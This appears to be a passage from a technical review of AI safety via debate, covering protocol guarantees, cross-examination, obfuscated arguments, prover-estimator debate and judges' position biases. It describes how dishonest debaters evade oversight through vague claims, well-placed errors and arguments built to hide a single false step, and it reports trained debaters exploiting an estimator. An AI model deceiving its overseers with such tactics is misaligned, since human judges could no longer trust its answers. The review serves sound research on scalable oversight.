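The full protocol of doubly-efficient debate goes through the task one step at a time instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which one step is to decide whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. One debater, Alice, predicts how likely a human is to say that it does, for instance 75%. The debaters then generate a random number together to determine whether the review continues as if the answer were yes or no. Each contributes part of the number without seeing the other's part, so Alice can't give honest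 probabilities and then pick whichever answer suits her at each step.

Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's prediction is wrong. The judge then asks human raters only the question from that step. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close to her prediction; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's final result stands.

This takes up to $T$ rounds, so a task of a million steps could need a million rounds instead of twenty. In most of them Bob just lets a step pass, and the judge checks at most one. The improvement over halving is in what the protocol guarantees:

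- The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%.
- Being honest takes only slightly more work than doing the task. With the sensitivity $K$ (explained below) held fixed, it grows as $T\log T$.
- The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task.

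The last guarantee depends on $K$, which measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in human judgement. If every judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final yes must shift by less than $K$ points. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, so the protocol saves work only when $K$ is well below the square root of $T$.

That condition excludes some natural tasks. One motivating example in the 2023 paper is a long contract in which every passage has to be right. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and passes only if a rater approves each one. If the chance of approval drops from 100% to 99.9% per clause, the chance that the whole contract passes drops from 100% to 37%. $K$ is then about 1,000, and reading the contract would take less work. Taking the majority of several ratings for each clause would make the result much less sensitive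 to such small changes.

Even when $K$ is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgement on the contested step. A tighter proof could probably reduce that number, but a constant number of samples can still be large.

Having an opponent matters to these guarantees. For precisely defined computations, a judge who can toss coins can check any PSPACE claim by questioning one untrusted prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this theorem fails when the computation can consult a black box, such as human judgement, so they have two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead develops doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for computations that consult a black box.

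### When the opening must contain the whole case

In competitive debating, speakers have to lay out their entire argument in an early speech. In a comment under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Elasky points out that in most theoretical work on AI debate, debaters instead build up their argument as the debate goes on. He cites a remark by Barnes that requiring debaters to present their full case in their openings limits debate to the complexity class MA.

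MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, whom Arthur doesn't trust, sends one message, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random coin tosses. If the true answer is yes, some message convinces Arthur with probability above 2/3. If it is no, every message has less than a 1/3 chance of convincing him. MA is roughly NP with a small allowance for error.

The limit arises because a patient enough judge could check a complete case without hearing from anyone else. An opponent can save her time by pointing to the weak step, but can't help her settle a question when every complete case is too long to check.

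The rota is an example of what this rules out. In ABA, Alice opens with only a rota and doesn't prove that the hospital could repair it after any ten absences. The evidence that it could is Bob's failure to name ten absences she can't handle. To prove it at the start, she would have to write out 22 quadrillion repairs or find a general argument, and there may not be one. The class shrinks because the first speech must be complete, not because the debate follows the AB pattern. Without that requirement, AB reaches $\Sigma_2$P, which contains all of MA.

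This may not be a serious loss at first. According to Elasky, Barnes also said that such debates might come first in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their full protocol to problems in MA, where Alice proposes a solution and justifies it step by step, and which they consider arguably the most important problems for safety. Their protocol still spares the judge from reading the whole argument. The restriction would matter more for a system whose reasoning had no write-up that a person could check in full, even with a lot of time.

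### What the theorems assume

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The results depend on ideal debaters and on a judge who never gets the final small claim wrong.

A judge with high average accuracy can still be fooled, because a dishonest debater can choose where to put the error. Suppose the judge would accept a wrong step at one place in a thousand. A million-step computation has about a thousand such places. Alice can run the program correctly until she reaches one, take a wrong step that changes the result, and continue correctly from there. Even if Bob leads the judge to that step, the judge will accept it and Bob will lose.

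The full protocol works with raters who disagree, but it cannot correct for a question that most of them get wrong, because it treats their answers as the standard. In slides on the same work, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list this kind of bias as a problem for future research. The paper also leaves open whether debate could tolerate a judge who errs on a limited number of questions or on a random selection of them.

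Halving also requires that the judge can read the halfway states. Barnes and colleagues warn that if a state is too large to describe precisely, a dishonest debater can describe it vaguely and decide later what the description meant. They address this by questioning separate copies of a debater, which in theory extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long proofs.

The honest debater also has to choose correctly every time. If Bob contests a half that is correct, Alice can defend it honestly and win. A Bob who picks the right half 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting through twenty exchanges without a mistake, and at 99% accuracy his chance is 82%. If he instead had three exchanges and chose among a hundred pieces in each, 95% accuracy would give him an 86% chance, although choosing among a hundred pieces is presumably harder. A designer with imperfect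 debaters may therefore prefer fewer turns and longer speeches, even when the theory allows many short ones.

Doubly-efficient debate makes Bob's job feasible by assuming that he can redo the steps of Alice's computation. If he can't redo the steps of an argument, he may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing where the error is. This is called the problem of obfuscated arguments.

All these gains also depend on each turn addressing a specific part of the one before. Barnes and colleagues found that this often didn't happen in their early free-text debates. The dishonest debater ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and both sides tended to repeat their most persuasive points. Barnes and colleagues then had the debaters pick one disputed claim for each new round and told the judge to decide the debate on the last claim. Without such a rule, a tenth speech may only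 restate the second, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect it to help.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that training may never find a winning strategy even when one exists. The paper studies how many wrong answers debaters give while they learn what the judge accepts. It fixes the number of exchanges in advance and doesn't compare debates of different lengths, so there is a theory of what longer debates can settle, but not yet one of how much harder they are to learn.

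## Making a debater commit before it hears the reply

A debater that speaks first is usually at a disadvantage, because its opponent can tailor its reply to what was said. But if the first speaker's claim is vague, it can wait for the attack and then decide what the claim meant, which gives it much of the benefit of speaking second.

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in their debates about physics. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, but in the early free-text debates even clever judges who spent about an hour often failed. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether a melting iceberg would still leave the water level unchanged if its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added another question, which gained it time and changed the subject. Barnes and colleagues then tied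 each round to a single disputed claim, but found that the dishonest debater could instead escape by being ambiguous. No debater can define every term in 250 characters, and the judge can't simply punish vagueness because honest debaters are vague too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

In one example, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water, and the question is whether the tub overflows when the air escapes. It doesn't, because the iceberg weighs practically the same as before and so displaces the same amount of water. The dishonest debater argues that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, which makes the tub overflow.

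"Its displacement" could mean the volume below the waterline of the ice alone, which increases, or of the ice and the trapped air together, which doesn't. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest one says it meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that the water spills, the dishonest one says it meant the total, and an increase in the total would make the water spill. Each defence works on its own, but the argument needs both meanings at once. The honest debater could explain this to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably in so little space.

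Their remedy is cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater:

1. The dishonest debater writes its argument, and the experimenter saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Before choosing what to attack, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air.
3. If the copy answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the last step, since more ice below the waterline doesn't mean that more water is pushed aside in total.
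4. If the copy answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the first step, since the air escapes instead of sinking.
5. If the copy avoids the question or answers it differently on different occasions, the honest debater shows the judge those answers.

The copy has to answer without knowing which step the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. The questioning also takes almost none of the judge's time, because it happens outside the debate and the judge sees only the exchange that a debater quotes.

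A glossary at the start would settle the meaning of a single ambiguous word as well as cross-examination does. Cross-examination is more useful when an argument has too many details to write down, because the debater has to settle them all in advance to be ready for a question about any of them. The theoretical version also requires the honest debater to know how the copy would answer, which is plausible when both debaters are copies of one model.

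The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and quote whichever answer it likes. This exposes an opponent that gives inconsistent answers, but it could also hurt an honest debater that is occasionally careless. If a copy of an honest debater gives a misleading answer 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

Experimenters can save a copy of a model but not of a person, so Barnes and colleagues devised alternatives for debates between humans. In one, a debater surprised by an answer can take the debate back to the point where the term first came up and choose their moves again. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In another, each debater has a partner who answers after reading only the debater's notes and the debate up to the disputed statement. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this method when they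 described it.

They also suspected that the game might have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. A dishonest debater has to agree with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to an opponent who is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose if they choose differently. The other team can beat a predictable choice, but teammates who choose at random will often fail to match. Training on such a game might never converge.

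### When neither debater can find the flaw

Cross-examination exposes a debater that changes its meaning, but it doesn't help against one that commits to a precise argument without knowing where the argument goes wrong. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often build such obfuscated arguments, even when both sides know that the conclusion is false.

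Their simplest illustration uses a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test can establish that the number has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some value $X$ and none above it. One of those statements must be false, but an honest debater who could tell which would be well on the way to factoring the number, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. (Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the test.)

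They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim $F$, the dishonest debater picks a statement $P$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things: that $P$ is true, and that $P$ implies $F$. If $P$ is false, the first assertion is wrong. If $P$ is true, the second is wrong. To defend either assertion, call it $S$, the debater picks a new statement $Q$ and asserts two more things: that $Q$ implies $S$, and that if $Q$ implies $S$, then $S$ is true. In formal logic, an implication is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. Both new assertions are therefore true when $S$ is true, and exactly one is false when $S$ is false. The debater can keep splitting every assertion this way. After ten rounds, counting the first split, there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false, and any one the judge checks is 99.9% likely to be true.

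A judge who rejected every long argument of this kind would reject many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out one honest argument, which reached about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' widest disagreement about any claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, so the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is sound, the other says it contains a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is fine.

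As far as the researchers could tell, such arguments could be constructed for every physics question they had been studying. They had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, so a better physicist might have found the flaws. But the finding still undermined the halving protocols, which need the honest debater to know which half to contest.

### Committing to probabilities

An honest debater who can't locate an error can still say how likely each step is to be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a protocol on this. Alice, the prover, splits up the claim and chooses which part to examine. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

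1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then comes out yes with the probability Bob gave, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the current claim into subclaims, and an agreed rule determines what the answers to them imply about the claim.
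3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. He can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from those probabilities gives each subclaim an answer, and the agreed rule turns them into an answer to the current claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
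5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they go back to step 2.
6. When a claim is small enough, the judge settles it. Alice again gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict and whether she named the right direction.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. Bob must rate every subclaim before he learns which one Alice will pick, and Alice must say whether his rating is too high or too low before she sees his new ratings. At the last step, a copy of Alice that has not seen any of the debate gives the judge the evidence, so she can't tailor it to the branch the debate reached.

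The rewards grow from one round to the next by a factor $\rho$, chosen in advance. Suppose the question is whether most of nine studies show that a drug works. Six do, and Alice says yes. With $\rho = 3$ and one round of splitting, the three stages have weights of 1/9, 1/3 and 1. The table shows Alice's average reward in two cases: when Bob is honest, and when he claims that the chance of a yes is only 10%.

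| Bob's estimates | Start | After the split | Judge's check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10% for the answer, then honest about the studies | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 10% for the answer, then 70% for each of the six good studies | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Bob loses the same amount whether or not he tells the truth about the studies. If he tells the truth, he contradicts his earlier 10%. To stay consistent, he has to say there is a 90% chance that two of the six good studies are wrong, which leaves each with a 70% chance of being right, and the judge then finds that the study Alice picked is sound.

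Suppose that Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into 100 parts, all of which must hold. One part is false, but neither debater can find it. Bob says that exactly one part is false, so he gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and each part a 99% chance. His estimates are consistent, and Alice earns nothing until the judge's check. If she then says that 99% was too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. Saying that it was too high also averages zero, so Bob can defend himself without finding the flaw.

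### What the proof requires

A dishonest Bob can use the same defence. Suppose all 100 parts are true and he gives the same estimates. With the weights above, Alice earns only the 0.01 from the judge's check, but she would have earned 0.11 against an honest Bob. Bob therefore does better by denying a true claim.

To prevent this, the proof requires Alice's argument to be stable. If each subclaim, taken separately, has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. In the drug example, at least two of the six favourable studies must be wrong before the majority changes. On average at most $6\varepsilon$ of them are wrong, so the chance that two or more are is at most $3\varepsilon$, and $\rho = 3$ is enough. A claim that needs all of its 100 parts requires $\rho = 100$. (An earlier preprint defined stability through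 conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Three co-authors of the current version found and corrected it.)

Raising $\rho$ to 100 would shrink the reward for a correct answer. With $d$ levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For one level, that is 1/9 when $\rho$ is 3 and 1/10,000 when $\rho$ is 100, which is so small that it is hard to learn from.

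When Alice is right, she can secure that reward only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and can find at least one stable way of splitting the claim. The guarantee against false answers doesn't depend on stability. Alice loses if her argument is correct but fragile, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as erring on the side of safety. This is a serious drawback in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, so they suggest having debaters write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

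For false answers, the guarantee is an average over many questions. Bob can hold Alice's average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that he can reduce by doing more work. He doesn't need to know the truth about every subclaim, only to give probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. The bound on his work grows quickly with the number of subclaims $q$, because it contains the factor $2^{3q}$. That is about 134 million for nine subclaims and hopeless for 99, so the protocol needs splits into a few parts.

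The proof also constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which in practice would take exponential computing power. It shows that a reasonably small strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find it.

### Stackelberg and dominant strategies

Bob's estimates have to suit the particular Alice he faces, so the guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, Alice, fixes her strategy first and Bob then chooses the best response to it. A strategy is a complete plan for every question and every turn, so leading is different from speaking first. An honest Alice can commit safely because her strategy works against any Bob, while Bob needs to know her strategy before he can build his own.

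If Alice can answer her subclaims and split them stably on nearly all questions, she answers a fraction greater than $1-5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly in every equilibrium of this kind. For 95% accuracy with $\rho = 3$, each condition may fail on at most one question in 900 with one level of splitting, and on at most one in 72,900 with five levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob for several updates each time Alice gets one, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has caught up with her.

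A dominant strategy would be easier to train towards, because it works whatever the other player does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a protocol that claims this for honest play by both debaters, for the same class of stable arguments:

1. Alice states her answer, splits it into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If these answers don't imply her main answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
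2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above the limit $\rho$, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they repeat the process on it.
4. After $d$ levels, the judge checks the one remaining claim, and Alice wins only if she answered it correctly.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that equals the smallest $\rho$ for which an argument is stable. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total of all the weights, and Bob also uses the weights to decide how often to pick each subclaim.

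In the drug example, at least two of the six studies that Alice counts as favourable must be wrong to overturn the majority, so Bob can give each a weight of 1/2, for a total of 3. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a one-in-three chance of finding a false subclaim by picking one of the six at random. If she had counted only five favourable studies, a single error would overturn the majority, and the sensitivity would be 5. With a limit of 3, she would lose at once, even if all five were sound.

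In prover-estimator debate, Bob commits to probabilities and Alice then chooses. Here Alice commits to answers, and the ones Bob tests are chosen at random. Bob never has to work out which subclaim is false, and he uses the same strategy whatever strategy Alice uses. He can also reject the 100-part argument as too sensitive.

Each run catches a wrong answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With five levels, nine subclaims per claim and $\rho = 3$, that is at least one run in 243, so about 730 runs would give a 95% chance of catching it. That is far fewer than the 59,049 claims at the bottom of the full argument. "Dominant" here means that following the rules is enough for Bob to beat any dishonest Alice, given enough runs. A Bob who happened to know which subclaim was false would catch Alice sooner by going straight to it.

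The paper also proves that no protocol treating human judgement as a black box can do much better if every split is at least this sensitive. In the same example, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 219 human judgements, even with help from an honest Bob.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Block-sensitivity debate |
|---|---|---|
| To win with a true answer | Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and has a stable split | The same |
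| To defeat a false answer | Bob's estimates must be fitted to Alice's strategy | Bob calculates the sensitivity and picks at random |
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over many questions | On each question, after enough runs |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | Dominant strategies |

Repeating the debate is risky if human judges are inconsistent. The proof assumes that the judge gives each small claim one fixed answer, so an honest Alice never loses a run and a single loss is enough to reject her answer. If judges wrongly ruled against her in one check out of 1,000, she would lose at least one of 730 runs about half the time. A designer could require several losses before rejecting an answer, but would then need more runs to tell an honest Alice from one whose error is hard to find.

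*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* reports no experiments with models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in what they say is the first full test of prover-estimator debate. Both debaters started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters, and argued about questions on long passages of text. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 served as judges. To imitate the Stackelberg order, Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every iteration and the prover at every fifth. They report that training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, because the debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that conveyed no information.

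Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the equilibrium in the theory and what training finds, and argue that the models' small size isn't the whole explanation. That may be right, but their experiment departs from the theory in other ways. They trained the estimator to match the judge's labels on subclaims instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward. They represented stability by taking a majority of several checks on the final claim, which makes the verdict less noisy but doesn't make the prover's argument less fragile. In debates without any training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. Their result is a reason to doubt that small models will learn this game easily, but only weak evidence about how more capable debaters would do under the published rules.

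## Whether judges favour the first or the last speaker

The second speaker can benefit from having read the opponent's speech, and a judge's bias towards the first or last position can help whichever side holds it. Most experiments measure the two effects together, and their results conflict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that people judging debates about detective stories sided more often with the first speaker. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that debating in turn can bias the judge towards the second speaker, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

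### Speaking order and reading order

Suppose an experimenter takes the lease debate in which Ben spoke second and shows the judge the same two speeches with Ben's first. If the judge tends to trust whatever she reads last, the new order helps Ana instead of Ben. But Ben still had Ana's speech to read when he wrote his own. To take away that extra information, the experimenter has to run a new debate in which Ben writes first.

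A full test therefore needs two debates on each question, one with each side writing first. Half the judges read each debate in the order in which the debaters wrote it, and half read it in reverse. Suppose the correct side then wins these shares of the verdicts (the figures are invented):

| | Judge reads the correct side first | Judge reads the correct side last |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side writes first | 60% | 50% |
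| Correct side writes second | 70% | 60% |

In this example, the correct side's win rate rises by ten percentage points when the judge reads it first and by ten when it writes second. In an ordinary sequential debate, the judge reads the speeches in the order they were written, so only two of the four conditions occur: the correct side either writes first and is read first, or writes second and is read last. It has one advantage in each and wins 60% of the time in both, so an experimenter who ran only ordinary debates would conclude that order made no difference.

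Reversing a transcript makes the judge read a reply before the speech it answers, and the judge may mark the reply down for being confusing. Labels stating who wrote first should help. The problem doesn't arise within a simultaneous round, where neither speech answers the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous rounds and swapped the two arguments in each, which turned 100 pairs of opposing statements into 200 debates.

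Studies that test debates in "both orders" don't always use the same method. According to a footnote in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Khan and colleagues (2024) kept the same debates and swapped only the order in which the judge read the two sides, while that paper's own experiments used a new debate for each order. Any consistent gap between Khan and colleagues' two versions is a position effect. If debaters speak in turn, a gap between newly generated debates also includes the value of having read the opponent's speech.

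### Discrimination and pull

Suppose an experimenter runs equal numbers of debates in which the correct side comes first and in which it comes second. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy when the correct side comes first and $b$ her accuracy when it comes second. Two quantities then summarise her verdicts:

$$d = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Discrimination, $d$, is the judge's accuracy averaged over the two positions. Positional pull, $p$, is positive if she favours the first speaker and negative if she favours the last. The first speaker wins with probability $a$ when it is right and $1-b$ when it is wrong, so its overall win rate is $1/2 + p$.

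Liu and colleagues found that participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gives a discrimination of 52% and a pull of 11 points, so the first speaker won about 61% of the debates. A judge who always picked the first speaker would have a discrimination of 50% and a pull of 50 points.

The 95% margin of error is the same for both quantities:

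$$\pm\, 0.98\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_a} + \frac{b(1-b)}{n_b}},$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of verdicts in each order. Liu and colleagues had 179 verdicts with the correct side first and 190 with it second, which gives a margin of about five points. The pull is therefore between roughly 6 and 16 points. Discrimination is between 47% and 57%, so these judges may have been no better than a coin toss. With 100 verdicts in each order, the margin would be nearly seven points. Reducing it to two points would take about 1,140 verdicts in each order, so a small experiment that finds no position effect hasn't ruled out a modest one.

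A pull of zero can also hide a lot of inconsistency. Suppose a model judges 100 debates, each in both reading orders. It is right both times on 50 and wrong both times on 10. It picks whichever side it reads first on 20, and whichever it reads last on the other 20. Its accuracy is then 70% in both positions and its pull is zero, although the reading order decided 40 of the 100 debates. An experimenter who can show a judge the same debate twice should therefore also count how often the verdict changes. (This is easy with a model. A person would remember the first reading.)

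### People judging detective stories

Liu and colleagues used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought that person guilty. Each side spoke three times, in the order ABABAB. The debaters first described the facts, then made their accusations, and finally gave rebuttals that could not introduce new evidence.

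Each of the 369 participants read one debate, turn by turn, and named the guilty suspect, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. Most read a debate in which Liu and colleagues had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by padding them or filling them with jargon. The other 72 read debates without such rewriting. Their accuracy was 75% when the correct side went first (32 people) and 32% when it went second (40 people). The pull towards the first speaker is half that gap, about 21 points, with a margin of about 10. Subtracting these 72 people from the total leaves a narrower gap for the rewritten debates, roughly 60% against 43%.

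Liu and colleagues had the correct side speak first in two stories and second in the other two. They say this balanced order let them estimate position effects without confounding, but the order never changed within a story, so every comparison between positions is also a comparison between different stories.

The stories seem to have differed a great deal. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and *The Diamond Necklace*, the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 72% and 66% of the participants who explained their verdicts in writing were right. In *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* and *The Missing Briefcase*, that debater spoke second, and 51% and 29% were right. The last two figures differ by 22 points despite the same speaking order. That is as large as the gap between 63% and 41%, so differences between the stories could account for the entire result.

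The written explanations suggest one such difference. *The Diamond Necklace* has a physical clue, heel marks in a carpet. Of the 34 participants who relied mainly on physical evidence in that story, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Participants cited physical evidence only three times in the two stories where the correct side spoke second. Those stories may have been harder to solve from the clues available.

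The margin of error calculated above doesn't cover this problem, because it accounts only for variation between people reading the same stories. Even if order had no effect, randomly choosing two of the four stories to have the correct side speak first would pick the two easiest one time in six.

Liu and colleagues also report that participants chose the side with the rewritten speeches 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. They applied the rewriting equally to both sides of every story, so we can fairly conclude that it helped. But the gap between 67% and 50% reflects the same preference for the first speaker in the same four stories, so it isn't independent evidence of that preference. Running each story again with the order reversed would settle whether participants favour the first speaker.

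### Model judges

In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that model judges in debates systematically preferred either the first or the second answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* then tested for the same bias across nine question sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old.

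In one study comparing debate with other protocols, researchers numbered the two answers 1 and 2 and averaged the numbers that each judge picked. A judge with no preference would average 1.5. The judges' averages often differed from 1.5, and the difference was larger in debates than in the other protocols. In the debates, the debater defending answer 1 was always called Alice, and Alice's argument always came first in the transcript, so the judges may have preferred the first speech, the answer listed first, or even the name. That overlap might also explain why the effect was larger in debates than when a judge answered alone.

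The same experimenters compared sequential with simultaneous turns and found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy. They took this as a sign that the second speaker's chance to rebut the final argument was unimportant. I think that conclusion is too strong. They varied whether the correct side spoke first or second, so a preference for either position would cancel out in the average accuracy. Suppose speaking second added ten percentage points to a debater's chance of winning, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy would fall by ten points when the correct side spoke first and rise by ten when it spoke second, leaving the average unchanged. To detect an advantage for the second speaker, they would have to compare how often Bob, who spoke second in the sequential debates, won with sequential and with simultaneous turns.

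Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also found no significant difference between the two arrangements. They used 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and let some of the debaters use a calculator. They measured the score an agent gets when arguing for the true answer minus its score when arguing for the false one. If the agent speaks in the same position both times, any advantage from that position raises both scores and largely cancels out. The measure is therefore poor at detecting whether judges favour a speaking position, though it is a good test of whether debate rewards honesty.

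That leaves Carro and colleagues' 2025 result as the main evidence for a bias towards the second speaker. Their debaters argued about subjective questions, both with and against their own beliefs. Such questions have no correct answer, so the result can show that judges favoured the second speaker, but not whether the order made them less accurate. If the judge read the speeches in the order they were written, we also can't tell whether the bias came from the second speaker's position or from the extra information that speaker had. The researchers still took the bias seriously enough to have debaters write simultaneously in their 2026 experiments.

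### Why the results might point in opposite directions

One possible explanation is that the second speaker could make little use of what it had read. Liu and colleagues planned the content of each speech in advance, let both sides draw on the same facts, and barred new evidence from rebuttals. When they rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttals still answered the original version. These limits would make any preference for the first speech easier to see. In a freer debate, the second speaker's extra information could outweigh that preference. Nobody has tested this on the same stories, although it would only require letting each side choose its arguments after reading the other's.

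The judges also differed, since Liu and colleagues used people and most other experiments used models. Liu and colleagues also had six models judge every debate, but used those verdicts to select rewritten debates that changed at least one model's verdict. Comparing how often people and models chose the first speaker in the four original debates would be an easy first step, although a proper comparison would need both speaking orders.

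The kind of question could affect the size of a position effect. Suppose the favoured position multiplies a side's odds of winning by 1.65. A side with an even chance then rises to 62%, while one with a 95% chance rises only to about 97%. A bias that is obvious on subjective questions, where neither side has decisive evidence, might therefore barely show on easy factual ones. This can't explain a change in the bias's direction, though, and testing it would also require the same judge to decide both kinds of question.

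Longer debates might also weaken the effect of an early speech. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had three LLM agents, one Republican, one Democrat and one neutral, discuss political topics in all six speaking orders. A separate model scored how strongly each speech agreed with a statement on the topic. Order had a significant effect on the scores for abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents leaned further right at the start if the Republican spoke first, and further left if the Democrat did. Most of the difference had gone by the closing remarks, after ten rounds.

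However, these were changes in what the agents said, and a judge reading the whole transcript might still be influenced by how it began. The comparison of one round with three in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* doesn't help either, because it again concerns average accuracy. The same experimenters counted each judge's picks by position, but all four judges were models, so the counts can't show whether people and models lean in opposite directions. Given the problem with the stories, the simplest explanation is that Liu and colleagues may not have found a first-speaker effect.

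### Older experiments on readers and jurors

In psychology, primacy is an advantage for what comes first, and recency is an advantage for what comes last. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements* (1959), Miller and Campbell arranged the transcript of a damages suit into two blocks, one for each side. They varied the gap between the blocks and the delay before participants gave their opinions, either of which could be a week.

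Participants favoured the second block of arguments (recency) when it came a week after the first and they gave their opinions immediately, by which time they had forgotten much of the first block. They favoured the first block (primacy) when the second followed it immediately and they answered a week later. Order made little difference when there was no delay at either point, or a week's delay at both. Most debate judges read everything in one sitting and decide at once, so this evidence suggests that order should have little effect on them.

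Hogarth and Einhorn proposed a more general model in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). A judge holds a belief $S$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each piece of evidence. If $s$ is the strength of the evidence, a simple version of their rule is:

- Evidence in favour changes $S$ to $S + (1-S)s$.
- Evidence against changes $S$ to $S - Ss$.

Each piece of evidence thus has more effect when the judge currently leans the other way. Suppose her belief in a claim starts at 0.5 and she hears one argument on each side, each with a strength of 0.6. If the argument in favour comes first, her belief rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If the argument against comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The last speaker wins in both cases, even though the arguments are equally strong. A judge who applied Bayes' rule to two independent pieces of evidence would reach the same belief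 in either order.

The rule applies most directly when people state a new belief after every item. If they answer only at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn expect primacy for a short series of simple items, because people form a first impression and adjust it too little. For a short series of complex items, they expect recency even when people answer only at the end, because people find it easier to update as they go. In a long series, people's attention fades, which favours the early items. A debate of two to six speeches is probably a short series of complex items, so the model predicts an advantage for the last speaker. This matches Carro and colleagues' result but not Liu and colleagues'.

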